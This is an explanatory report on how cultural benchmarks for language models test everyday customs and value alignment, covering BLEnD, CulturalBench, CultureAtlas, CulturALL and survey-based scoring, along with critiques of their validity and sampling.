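# Benchmarks of everyday cultural knowledge and benchmarks of cultural value alignment

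## Two questions a cultural benchmark can ask

A cultural benchmark is a set of test questions for measuring how well an AI system handles the customs and convictions of a particular society. Some contain questions about daily life, such as what people eat at a festival, how pupils greet a teacher, or what counts as rude at table. Others contain moral, religious and political questions from opinion surveys, and a system scores well when its answers resemble those of a country's people. Both kinds respond to the worry that a handful of systems now serve users all over the world even though, as Pawar, Park and colleagues point out in *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (2025), developers train them mostly on Western-centric data.

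The benchmarks in this report test language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) defines a language model as any model for producing natural language. In current practice, this means a program that developers have tuned on enormous amounts of internet text to predict the next word of a sequence. The prompt is the text that a user or tester types in. A benchmark is a curated collection of questions and answers used to score a model's performance as a number. Each question is an item, and the answer key is whatever the benchmark's makers count as correct. When researchers write that a model "knows" a custom, they may mean only that it answers questions about the custom correctly.

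### Practices and values

Many researchers in this field start from the model of culture by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, known for comparing more than 100,000 questionnaires from IBM employees in 40 countries. In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, he compares culture to an onion. The outer layer is symbols: words, dress, gestures and objects whose particular meaning only members recognise. The next layer is heroes, real or imaginary people with traits the culture prizes. The third is rituals, collective activities such as greetings and ceremonies that aren't strictly needed for practical purposes but that members consider essential. Hofstede calls these three layers practices. Outsiders can observe them but may not understand what they mean to members.

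Values are at the core of Hofstede's onion. He describes them as strong emotions with a plus and a minus pole, such as good and evil, decent and indecent, or clean and dirty. Children absorb values before they can discuss them. Researchers therefore have to infer values from how people act, including how they answer questionnaires, though Hofstede cautions against always taking those answers literally.

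In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) gave Indian and American participants a writing task for each layer of the onion. Participants described their favourite food, public figure and festival. For the core, they wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers chose this everyday exchange because it would evoke values without naming any.

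Everyday cultural knowledge is correct information about a group's ordinary practices, such as those involving food, festivals, etiquette, school, work and family life. A cultural value is what members of the group consider good, important or right, regardless of what they usually do. Even one person's practices and values can differ. For example, someone may drink at every wedding but think drinking is wrong. A person who never drinks may not consider it a moral question at all.

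Social norms, the shared expectations about which behaviour is acceptable in a given situation, fit the onion less neatly. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) quotes an item from NormAd, a benchmark of short etiquette stories, in which a guest eats with her left hand at a friend's dinner. People in India avoid eating with the left hand, a practice any visitor can observe. But the friend may also disapprove because of a value, respect for hygiene at meals.

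Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that critics find frameworks such as Hofstede's cultural dimensions (scores that place each country on scales like individualism) too simple, because they treat nations as culturally homogeneous. They still use these frameworks to structure early work. Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, is more critical. Hofstede defined culture as a "collective programming of the mind", and Mwesigwa argues that defining culture so narrowly and then capturing it in a dataset risks stereotyping the people concerned. He wants researchers to begin by asking "when is culture?", meaning in which relations and circumstances a practice or value comes to matter. His objection applies more to the idea that each country has a single core of values than to the distinction between what people do and what they think is right, which doesn't depend on the rest of Hofstede's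 onion model.

### One topic in three forms

Take one topic, alcohol, and one country, Indonesia, where most people are Muslim and where Christian and Hindu minorities also live.

"What do guests usually drink at a wedding in Indonesia?" is a question of everyday cultural knowledge. People who have been to such weddings can confirm or reject an answer, and if several drinks are common, the answer key can list them all. CulturalBench, a collection of 1,227 multiple-choice questions, uses this kind of check: five annotators with expertise in the local culture verified each question. Customs can also vary within a country. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024) gives the example of tofu pudding in China, which is typically sweet in the south and salty in the north. Locals can confirm this variation too, and a more careful question can account for it. A model that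 gets the pudding wrong has made a factual mistake, regardless of anyone's convictions.

The question "Is drinking alcohol morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, or not a moral issue?" works differently, because no single Indonesian can confirm the answer for Indonesia. Researchers have to ask many people. Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025 about the morality of alcohol, gambling, affairs and other matters. Christian Today's *In many countries, people see others as morally good* notes that views on alcohol varied widely. Such a survey produces a response distribution, the share of people who choose each option.

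A distribution can be very flat. Agarwal and colleagues print one for a different survey question, whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country:

| Answer | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 30% | 4% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% |
| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% |
| Very bad | 17% | 63% |
| Refused | 19% | under 1% |

"Very good" is the most common Indian reply, but fewer than a third of respondents gave it. Marking it as the correct Indian answer would misrepresent the rest. A value benchmark therefore needs the whole distribution of replies, or some average of it, as its answer key.

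The answer key also goes out of date. According to Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely to View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026), the share of Indian adults who call divorce morally wrong rose from 53% to 65% in about a decade, while in Indonesia and Mexico it fell by about 10 percentage points. These changes are hard to reconcile with Hofstede's claim that national values take generations to change, unless opinions about divorce belong to a more superficial layer of culture than the values he describes.

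A model has no nationality, which further complicates the value question. A tester can ask the question without naming a country or identity and record the model's default answer. The tester can also use a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a member of a named group, such as an average person in Indonesia. A forecasting prompt instead tells the model to predict how Indonesians answer. This makes the value question close to a knowledge question, because the survey result is a fact that the model can get right or wrong.

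Suppose a user writes: "Six colleagues from Indonesia are coming to dinner on Saturday. Can you suggest a menu?" The prompt mentions neither alcohol nor religion. A model might answer the wedding question correctly, reproduce the survey percentages, and still suggest beef cooked in red wine, with a bottle of wine to go with it. Failures roughly like this do occur. Agarwal and colleagues recall an Arabic-language model that linked prayer with drinking alcohol.

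Even perfect knowledge of the survey would not settle the menu. Hofstede warns against applying the characteristics of a society to the individuals in it, an error that sociologists call the ecological fallacy. One of the six guests may be a Balinese Hindu who enjoys wine, another may be a Muslim who also drinks, and a third may be distressed to learn that the sauce contained wine. The model still has to respond, and it could reasonably leave alcohol out, suggest it separately with a caution, or ask the host what the guests eat and drink. Leaving wine out of the sauce would do very little harm, whereas adding it without telling the guests could spoil the evening. A thoughtful friend would probably give that difference more weight than any national percentage.

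Context-appropriate judgement means responding in a way that fits the people and the situation, including when the prompt names no norm. *CURE* (2025), a proposed benchmark, treats this as going beyond endorsing stated values. It places norms in realistic scenarios and requires models to justify their decisions in free text, so that graders can assess the reasons as well as the choice.

### Construct validity and the label "cultural alignment"

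Whether a correct answer to the wedding question is evidence about the dinner is a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its name says it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where traits such as personality can't be observed directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The paper describes a benchmark as a task and a scoring metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In one well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. Construct validity is then the degree to which the score supports claims about the phenomenon. Kearns says that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics test.

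Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures are rough, since pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. Culture seems especially hard to define and to test realistically, because scholars dispute what it means and answering a multiple-choice question about weddings is very different from planning a meal as a host.

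One of their recommendations applies directly to the dinner. If a task requires knowledge that it does not aim to measure, they advise testing that knowledge separately. A model could include wine in every course because it has no information about Indonesia, or because it has the information and did not use it. A tester cannot tell which from the menu alone.

Researchers use the phrase "cultural alignment" for tests of both knowledge and values, which makes such distinctions harder to keep. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, find two definitions in the literature. Under the first, developers tailor a system to mirror the collective beliefs, values and norms of a user group. Under the second, an aligned model reflects the group's whole way of life, including its knowledge, art, law and customs. The resulting schemas include examples as different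 as the claim that Singaporeans value being on time, the location of Singapore's Merlion statue, and a survey question on whether men make better business executives than women. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, use the phrase just as broadly when they criticize tests of cultural alignment for reducing culture to "static facts or values".

In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal and colleagues use "cultural alignment" to cover ten questions from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of values and beliefs, along with opinion questions from Pew, factual questions from CulturalBench and etiquette stories from NormAd. One item is the moral question about alcohol, and another is which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey (Hanuman). A model that misses Hanuman has made a factual error, but one whose answers on alcohol differ from those of Indians disagrees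 with a population or has failed to predict it. Whether anyone ought to correct that difference is a separate question. The study reports values and practices separately so that readers can distinguish them, which they couldn't do from the phrase "lacks cultural alignment" alone.

The narrower term "cultural value alignment" avoids the confusion. It means how closely a model's answers to value questions match those of a stated population. Orlowski and colleagues would deny that alignment is a property of models at all. In their view, it exists only in single interactions, because an output that suits one prompt may not suit another. This doesn't seem to rule out all measurement, since a tester can sample many interactions and count how many outputs suit their prompts. But it is a reason not to assume that a questionnaire score predicts how a model will behave in a particular interaction.

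### How surveys of the field sort the benchmarks

Published overviews distinguish cultural knowledge from cultural values but disagree about where to draw the line. *CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides existing tests into factual question answering and the evaluation of values and moral reasoning. In its comparison table, BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday life, covers only behaviour and habits; WorldValuesBench covers only values and society; and KorNAT, a Korean benchmark, covers both. The table promotes the paper's own framework, the only one with a tick in every column, so it is best treated as a rough guide.

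Liu and colleagues reviewed 127 publications and made finer distinctions. They list knowledge, values, and norms and morals as separate elements of culture, alongside linguistic elements such as dialect and social ones such as the relationship between speakers. Values in their scheme need not involve ethical judgement (beauty standards are an example), so the moral question about alcohol would seem to belong under norms and morals. Yet they discuss the Pew and World Values surveys, where such questions come from, under values. They also note that researchers sometimes use "common sense" and "norms" interchangeably.

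Pawar and colleagues, who cover more than 300 papers, draw the boundary differently again, counting norms, morals and values as cultural knowledge along with common sense and artefacts. They treat cultural alignment, meaning that a model's views match those of a group, as one part of a wider ability they call cultural awareness. This ability begins with recognising the social context of a task and whether culture matters to it. They find that most work so far has gone into datasets for contexts that researchers fixed in advance, and less into testing whether a model can detect the context by itself. A model has to detect the context to answer the host's request for a menu, since the only cue is the word "Indonesia".

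## Everyday cultural knowledge and how it is tested

To plan a menu for Indonesian colleagues, a model needs to know what people in Indonesia eat and drink. Language models learn from text, but people rarely write this kind of information down. *BLEND* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of what people usually keep in the back yard of a house. People who grew up in a country can answer that, but encyclopedia articles about the country seldom mention it. Researchers who want to test how much of this a model has still learned usually have to collect the answers from people.

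### Everyday knowledge, encyclopedic facts and stereotypes

Everyday cultural knowledge includes facts such as when people eat dinner and what snacks children take to school. Checking these facts requires evidence of what residents do, whereas one official document is enough to confirm an encyclopedic fact such as the name of a country's capital. Because households differ, the most anyone can truthfully say about dinner time is that many or most people eat at about a certain hour.

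Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, describe how the makers of BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday life, tried to get questions of this sort. The makers encouraged question writers to ask, for example, what time people in a region typically have dinner. They told the writers to avoid purely factual and yes/no questions, such as whether people there celebrate Chinese New Year. They also ruled out stereotyped questions, such as who usually does the house chores.

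That example is strange, because chores are part of daily life and a household survey could answer the question for most countries. Presumably the makers did not want to reward a model for saying that women do the housework, even in countries where this is mostly true. So what a benchmark treats as everyday knowledge depends partly on which true generalisations its makers are willing to have a model repeat.

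A stereotype is a generalisation that someone applies to a group without regard to variation or circumstances, so it isn't necessarily false. When Myung and colleagues examined wrong answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, they found that it frequently answered food questions about West Java, a province of Indonesia, with seblak, one of the region's most famous dishes. Seblak does come from West Java, which is useful for a model to know, but GPT-4 mistakenly gave it as the answer to almost any question about food.

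### How Myung and colleagues built BLEnD

BLEnD covers 16 countries and regions and 13 languages. Myung and colleagues first asked at least two native annotators from each place for 10 to 15 questions in each of six categories. They then removed duplicates and questions that could fit only one country, such as those containing a local proper noun. That left 500 questions: 105 about food, 92 about holidays and leisure, 88 about sport, 84 about education, 68 about work and 63 about family. Each question is a template, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", in which the name of a country or region replaces "your country".

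Every place gets the same 500 questions, so a tester can compare a model's score for Ethiopia with its score for the United States. But the shared questions leave out customs with no counterpart elsewhere, such as Nyepi, the Balinese day of silence, even though it is one of the most distinctive parts of life in Bali.

Five people from each place then answered every question. They were native speakers who had spent more than half their lives there, a condition the researchers could not fully meet for North Korea. Each person gave one to three short answers, or replied that the question did not apply or had no specific answer. When someone did not know, the researchers discarded the reply and asked for another, until they had five valid replies or more than five people had said they did not know. One or two local reviewers removed answers from people who had misunderstood the question, merged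 variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep", and translated everything into English. Each question therefore has a list of answers with vote counts.

Suppose the five Indonesian annotators had replied to the snack question like this (the votes are fictional):

| Annotator | Answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | biscuits, fried banana |
| 2 | biscuits |
| 3 | sweet biscuits, fruit |
| 4 | fruit, jelly |
| 5 | rice crackers |

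After the reviewers merge "biscuits" and "sweet biscuits", biscuits have three votes, fruit has two, and fried banana, jelly and rice crackers have one each. In the short-answer test, a reply is correct if it matches anything on this list. "Jelly" therefore gets the same credit as "biscuits", although only one of the five annotators mentioned it, and "bread" is marked wrong even if many Indonesian children eat it at preschool. Myung and colleagues ask a model each question both directly and with a persona prompt, and average the results. A country's score is the percentage of questions the model gets right.

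BLEnD also has an English-only multiple-choice test. Here the correct option is the answer with the most votes, so biscuits would be right. The three wrong options are answers people gave about their own snacks, one from each of three other countries. Myung and colleagues dropped questions on which every answer had a single vote, since this suggests that the country has no typical answer. They also dropped questions that any annotator had marked as inapplicable.

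The three votes for biscuits are close to BLEnD's real average of 3.16 votes out of five for the most popular answer to a question. So nearly two in five local people did not name the most common answer, even though they could list up to three. The lenient rule in the short-answer test is reasonable because many locals would fail questions about their own daily lives if only the top answer counted. But leniency makes a question with eight accepted answers easier than one with two, so a country whose annotators gave more answers may have an easier test.

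Five people is also a very small sample. If each person names one snack and one Indonesian in five would say bread, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that nobody in a random group of five says it, and the benchmark then marks bread as wrong. The multiple-choice key has a similar problem. If 60% of a country would say biscuits and 40% would say fruit, fruit wins the vote among five random people about 32% of the time. The annotators were also not a random sample. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that some groups of five came from the same locality, and that most of the language experts who helped were academics proficient in English.

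### The same questions in two formats

For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) let annotators choose situations from their own experience, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with a packet of tissues. An AI assistant turned each situation into a question with four options, which the annotators could then revise to make it harder for an AI model that tried to answer it. The researchers collected more than 3,600 questions this way and removed about 600 that weren't relevant to any region.

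Five people from the region then checked each remaining question. They could tick several options or say that no option was correct. Chiu and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer, which left 1,696 questions on 45 countries and regions. The set of 1,227 questions mentioned earlier is another version of the benchmark. This filter allows much less disagreement than BLEnD does. The top answer to a BLEnD question gets 3.16 votes on average, so a typical question would fail the four-out-of-five test, although people agree more easily when they tick options than when they think of answers themselves. The answers in CulturalBench are therefore more widely agreed on, but they reflect less of the variety that a visitor would find.

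Chiu and colleagues present the same questions in two formats:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick one of four options | Judge each of the four options true or false |
| Credit | For the correct option | Only if all four judgements are correct |
| Random guessing | 25% | 6.25% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 89.6% | 61.4% |
| People | 92.4% | 92.4% |

The best model is nearly level with people in one column and about 30 percentage points behind in the other, though both columns cover the same subject matter. One explanation is that multiple choice allows guessing. To test this, Chiu and colleagues used an embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. They computed lists for the country's name and for each option, and always picked the option whose list was most similar to the country's. This method doesn't use the question,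 yet it was right 40.4% of the time, because an option can be associated with a country whatever the question is about, as chopsticks are with China.

Some of the drop, however, occurs because the Hard format requires a model to judge all four options correctly. A model that judges each option correctly 88.5% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right about 61% of the time (0.885⁴), which is almost exactly o1's Hard score. Its errors are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows that a model can be right about most individual statements and still get a low Hard score. The 28-point fall therefore does not measure how much o1 was guessing on the Easy format.

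In the Hard format, 142 of the questions have more than one right option. For example, chopsticks and spoons are both reasonable answers to a question about which utensils Chinese people usually use. The models averaged 49.6% on questions with one right answer and 20.9% on questions with several, while people's scores differed by only 6.1 points. The scoring rule can't explain this gap, because both kinds of question require four judgements. Chiu and colleagues think models choose the most typical answer and reject the rest, which resembles what GPT-4 did with seblak.

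### Customs collected from the web

Recruiting five people in every place is slow and expensive. Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *No Culture Left Behind*, instead built the CultureAtlas dataset mostly with software. They downloaded Wikipedia pages on topics such as dining etiquette and marriage for countries all over the world, followed links up to two steps from those pages, and split the text into sentences. They used a language model to help select sentences that describe a general custom, then edited each to make sense by itself. One of these true items is that in southern China married people give red envelopes at Chinese New Year to unmarried people, mostly children.

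A language model generated fictitious customs on the same topics for the false items. One was that Chinese pupils give their teachers red envelopes containing handwritten thank-you notes at the end of each term. Fung and colleagues used GPT-4 to discard the obviously absurd ones, then searched the web and discarded any that a page supported. The model under test must label each statement true or false.

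CultureAtlas covers 193 countries, more than 10,000 cities and 2,557 ethnolinguistic groups, too many for any team to recruit five annotators in each. Human checking was limited, however. Five judges looked at 10 random samples from each processing step, and accepted 93.2% of the finished true items and 92.0% of the false ones. The judges came from or identified with groups in the United States, China, Korea and India, all of which are well documented. For a region with little text online, failing to find a custom on the web is poor evidence that nobody practises it.

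The results also look very different from BLEnD's. Fung and colleagues report an F-score, which is high only when a model finds most of the true statements and rarely accepts false ones. ChatGPT scored almost as well for countries such as Laos and Bhutan (92.1 out of 100) as for countries such as the United States and France (93.6). On BLEnD's short answers, GPT-4's best and worst scores were 57 percentage points apart. The tests differ in language and format as well as in their sources, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of using Wikipedia. But developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, and a model can more easily recognise a sentence as true if it has already read it there. A test made from web pages probably measures how well a model has learned what is on the web more than it measures knowledge of customs that aren't recorded there.

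### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Myung and colleagues tested 16 models on BLEnD. The models' average scores on short-answer questions in local languages were 79.22% for the United States, 69.08% for Spain, 50.78% for Iran, 41.92% for North Korea, 21.18% for Northern Nigeria and 12.18% for Ethiopia. The Ethiopian questions were in Amharic, so the score reflects both limited knowledge of Ethiopia and poor Amharic. Models generally scored higher in the local language than in English when that language had a lot of digital text, such as Spanish or Chinese, and lower when it had little.

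Language can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 scored 31.63 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea even though both sets of questions were in Korean. It often answered questions about North Korea from a South Korean point of view. It also made cruder mistakes elsewhere, such as replying in Turkish to some questions in Azerbaijani and naming a nonexistent basketball star in Azerbaijan. Nearly half of the wrong answers that reviewers examined for Ethiopia were stereotypical.

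Ousidhoum and colleagues extended BLEnD to 33 pairs of a language and a culture for a 2026 competition, using new annotators and the same kinds of question. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model used for comparison, averaged 59.5% on the new short-answer questions, and the top-ranked team only matched it. A large gap between countries remained, from 85.2% for Singapore in English to 31.2% for Morocco in Arabic. Scores also still varied with language. GPT-4.1 scored 60% on Ireland in English but 41% in Irish, whereas on France it did better in French (78.6%) than in English (67.4%). These averages cover different places from the 2024 ones, so comparing them doesn't measure how much models have improved.

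A high score on the original BLEnD questions is now hard to interpret. Ousidhoum and colleagues base their main results on the new data because the benchmark has been public since 2024 and developers may have trained some models on it. A low short-answer score is also hard to interpret. The software removes differences such as accents and word endings, then looks for an exact match, so a model gets no credit for a correct synonym missing from the list of accepted answers. Ousidhoum and colleagues accept this because a looser rule would treat similar customs as identical, such as having a croissant for breakfast and having cake.

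Newer benchmarks are designed to be harder. In *CulturALL*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests contain too much encyclopedic trivia and too few of the tasks people want help with, such as planning a trip. CulturALL has 2,610 items in 14 languages about 51 regions, and each item is set in a scenario. To answer one Chinese example, a model has to work out which festival falls in late August, recall its customs, and know what different flowers symbolise. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 44.48% of the items right with web search and 37.89% without it. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 37.59% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 36.70%, both without search.

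The models' scores are low partly because Lin and colleagues selected for difficult items. They first tried each draft item on three older models. If two or more answered correctly, annotators tried to make the item harder, for example by replacing Hong Kong with the MacLehose Trail, a hiking route there. The team later removed every item that all 15 model set-ups in the study had solved. The scores therefore don't show that these models fail at most everyday cultural tasks. They are useful for comparing models and for showing that web search helps, at least for Gemini. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

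CulturALL's choice of questions about a country such as Spain may sometimes reflect what a Chinese visitor found worth posting online. Lin and colleagues relied on 15 volunteers, and those responsible for Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese were Chinese nationals who had studied the language for between eight and twenty years. For some other items, the team used Chinese search terms to find posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, and translated them into the language of the country concerned. The answers may well be correct, since a peer reviewer checked every item.

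### What a high score shows

A model with a high short-answer score on BLEnD can usually give an answer that at least one of five local people also gave. It can't easily do this by luck, because the questions come without answer options. A high multiple-choice score is weaker evidence of local knowledge. BLEnD's wrong options are typical of other countries, so a model that recognises churros as Spanish and kimchi as Korean can eliminate them without knowing what Indonesian preschool children eat.

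Elimination seems to raise scores without changing their order much. Myung and colleagues compared multiple-choice and short-answer scores across countries and found linear correlations of 0.93 when the short answers were in local languages and 0.98 when they were in English. So multiple choice may be good enough for finding which countries a model handles worst, but it is much less suitable for estimating how much the model knows about any of them.

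Countries are a rough stand-in for cultures. Most of BLEnD's 16 places are whole countries, though it also has separate questions for West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria. Chiu and colleagues recruited narrower groups, such as African Americans or residents of Wales, when a question concerned them. A model could still get a perfect score on a benchmark's Indonesia questions without being able to answer any about how Balinese Hindus eat. Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) note in *ChronoCulture* that most cultural benchmarks also treat culture as fixed, though snacks and working hours change.

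Then there is the matter of who decides which facts are worth testing. MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Authenticity*, used an international survey that asked people which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important in their own culture. The team had a language model sort the replies from nine countries into categories, then checked a sample by hand. Set beside the proportions of questions in BLEnD, the results are striking:

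| Topic | Share of what people called important | Share of BLEnD's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and physical spaces | 45.2% | No category |
| Customs | 14.2% | No separate category |
| Food | 7.2% | 21.0% |
| Sport | 0.5% | 17.6% |

The things people value about their culture seem to differ from the things that make convenient questions. When Chiu and colleagues asked Italians to write questions for CulturalBench, 39% of the questions were about food. In the survey, food made up 11% of what Italians mentioned, and architecture and physical spaces made up half. However, the two columns come from different sets of countries, and the wording of the survey may have influenced the replies, since people who read "artifacts" are likely to think of temples and monuments.

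Food is still a reasonable topic for a benchmark, because someone who considers the local temple the most important thing in their culture may ask a chatbot mainly about recipes. For the dinner with six guests, knowing recipes matters more than knowing about the temple. But a developer who reads a BLEnD score as a grade for "Indonesian culture" has adopted the benchmark's priorities, which Indonesians may not share.

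MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues also asked three models to describe each country's culture, and compared the topics the models mentioned with the survey. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the match was worse for countries culturally more distant from the United States. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant trend. The three models' errors followed nearly the same pattern, with correlations above 0.97, and the team suspects a common bias in training data. A factual quiz would not detect this problem, since every sentence in such a description could be true.

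### "Culture is not trivia"

A more fundamental criticism is that lists of facts are the wrong way to represent culture. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) draw on linguistics and anthropology to argue that people create culture by interacting, so what a practice means depends on who is doing it and to whom. They cite a study of Asian American high school students who sometimes spoke English with a "foreign" accent. A student might use the accent to accommodate immigrant parents at home and to mock someone at school. An entry of the form "in group X, people do Y" cannot record that the same behaviour has opposite meanings in the two settings.

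Zhou and colleagues reviewed the limitations that researchers acknowledged in 57 papers on culture and language technology. In 40% of the papers, the researchers said they covered only a small subset of cultures. In 28% they worried about missing variation within groups, and in 12% about treating culture as static. In 36% they used nationality to separate cultures. Zhou and colleagues attribute all of these limitations to the lack of a theory of what culture is. On that view, adding another 20 countries to a benchmark would improve its coverage but not solve the main problem.

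Zhou and colleagues most strongly criticize datasets that researchers mine from what people write about cultures, and they include Fung and colleagues' work among these. They start with the example of Americans calling fizzy drinks "pop", which can indicate that a speaker comes from the Midwest. Once people notice the pattern, "Midwesterners say pop" itself becomes a piece of cultural knowledge, and people may keep repeating such claims after the habit has faded. Pittsburghers, for example, still have a reputation that grew out of the city's industrial working class, though many residents now work in hospitals and universities. A program that collects statements about a group therefore learns what writers believe about it, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that it can only learn stereotypes.

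"Only" seems too strong, since a belief about a group can be both widespread and correct, as the one about seblak is. They do acknowledge that such beliefs can still be useful because they come from real practices. The argument also applies less to BLEnD, whose annotators described places where they had lived for most of their lives and answered questions about things too ordinary for most people to write about. It still applies in part, because a person who names a "common" snack is reporting a belief about other people's children, and five such beliefs are not equivalent to a survey of what children eat.

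The best reply to the criticism comes from the same paper, in which Zhou and colleagues concede that many useful systems don't need cultural competence in this full sense. A shopping program should not buy food that breaks the user's religious dietary laws, and an image generator should show the right currency. They call this goal localisation, after the long-standing practice of adapting software to different markets. Developers would specify what an application is for and who will use it, then test the knowledge those users need. A recipe service might need facts about local substitutes for an ingredient. For a health chatbot, differences in how well patients understand medical terms could matter more than nationality.

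This reply supports using knowledge tests such as BLEnD or CulturalBench to find particular gaps, but not to produce a single score for how well a model understands a culture. If a model invents an athlete or answers an Azerbaijani question in Turkish, a developer has a specific error to fix, whichever theory of culture is right. The host's request for a menu also needs only fairly modest localisation. The model needs to know that many Indonesians avoid pork and alcohol, which a short list of facts can supply, though later tests suggest that models don't always apply such facts even when they know them.

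## Cultural values and how agreement with them is scored

Someone can know that many Indonesians avoid alcohol without knowing how many think drinking is wrong. Finding that out takes a survey, and researchers build value benchmarks from surveys. They give a language model the survey's questions and compare its answers with those of a country's people. Cultural value alignment, as these researchers measure it, is how closely the answers match.

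Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, argue that the way people divide on a topic distinguishes one culture from another. Some Danes oppose abortion, for example, but the topic is much less contentious in Denmark than in the United States. On this view, a model's answers for Denmark should be scored against the full distribution of Danish opinion, and an aligned model would reproduce the minority view as well as the majority view.

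Some researchers use a simpler key. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, took 260 questions from the World Values Survey and reduced each of 18 countries to its most common answer. They number the answer options and score a model by how far its numbers are from the country's:

Score = 100 × (1 − √Σ(a − r)² ÷ largest possible distance)

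Here a is the country's most common answer to a question, r is the model's answer, and the sum is over all the questions. On the question about military rule, a model that always answered "very good" would get the full score for India, although 70% of Indians chose a different answer.

Choenni and Shutova (2025), in *Self-Alignment*, also use the majority answer. They had models complete each of 237 survey statements ten times, choosing between two options, such as whether religion is important or unimportant to the speaker. They counted a statement as misaligned unless all ten replies matched the country's majority answer. So if 70% of a population call religion important, a model that calls it important in seven of its ten replies fails, even though it matches the population's split exactly. Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model from Meta, failed on 117 of the 237 statements when compared with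 the United States, though its replies to some of those may have been close to the population's split.

### From survey questions to model tests

The World Values Survey covers large, representative samples of people in 120 countries and territories, and its most recent wave ran from 2017 to 2022. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) combined 353 questions from that wave with 2,203 from Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, which deal with politics, media, technology, religion and ethnicity. Their benchmark, GlobalOpinionQA, pairs each of its 2,556 multiple-choice questions with the share of people in each country who chose each option. One question is whether employers should give priority to people of their own country over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

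A country's distribution of answers comes from counting people, but a model is a single respondent. Researchers have found several ways to get a distribution from a model. Before a model prints a word, it computes a probability for every word it could print. Durmus and colleagues recorded these probabilities for the answer options, and treated a probability of 0.7 for "agree" as equivalent to 70% of a population agreeing. Agarwal and colleagues did the same, but averaged over different orders of the options in case a model favoured, for example, whichever came first. They left OpenAI's GPT-4o out of this test because they couldn't get its probabilities.

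The alternative is to ask the same question many times and count the replies. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reviews earlier work of this kind, including *Which Humans?* (2023), which collected 1,000 replies to each question from GPT-3.5 and compared them with survey data from 65 nations. It also covers WorldValuesBench, a large benchmark made from the same wave of the World Values Survey. GPT-3.5 did best of the three early models tested on it, but came within a distance of 0.2 of the human distribution on fewer than 75% of the items.

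Comparing a model's answer probabilities with the percentages of people who hold each view is useful because a tester may want to know what mixture of answers users will see. But even if a model gives an answer with probability 0.7 and 70% of people believe that answer, the model's figure only describes how likely it is to print certain words. Matching the proportions in a population doesn't mean that the model contains separate liberal and conservative groups.

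*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B with people's answers to 101 World Values Survey questions. It covers 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic with Morocco and English with Kenya, and uses four kinds of prompt, for a total of 21,008 responses across the four models.

Other researchers use the Values Survey Module, Hofstede's questionnaire for comparing nations. It has 24 questions, including how important it is, in an ideal job, to have a boss you can respect. Equations in the manual turn a group's average answers into scores on six dimensions, including individualism and power distance (how far people accept that power is shared unequally). Because the equations use averages, two countries with the same average answers get the same scores even if answers vary far more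 in one of them.

Hofstede recommends 50 respondents for each population, so *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) had each model complete the survey 50 times for each country it was told to represent. This matches the recommended number but hardly serves its purpose, because fifty people are a better sample than one only if they differ, and fifty runs of one model mostly show how random its output is. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) collected 20 surveys per population and changed "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel" to make sure the models replied. The new wording is closer to asking for a prediction about other people than to asking about one's own values.

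The manual's own warnings are a more serious obstacle. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) points out that the manual warns against comparing two groups' scores unless the groups are alike in every respect except nationality, and against comparing new scores with the published ones. A language model has no age, job or education, so researchers can't match it with any group of people. Researchers who subtract a model's score from a country's published score therefore go against the manual's advice, and the size of the difference is hard to interpret.

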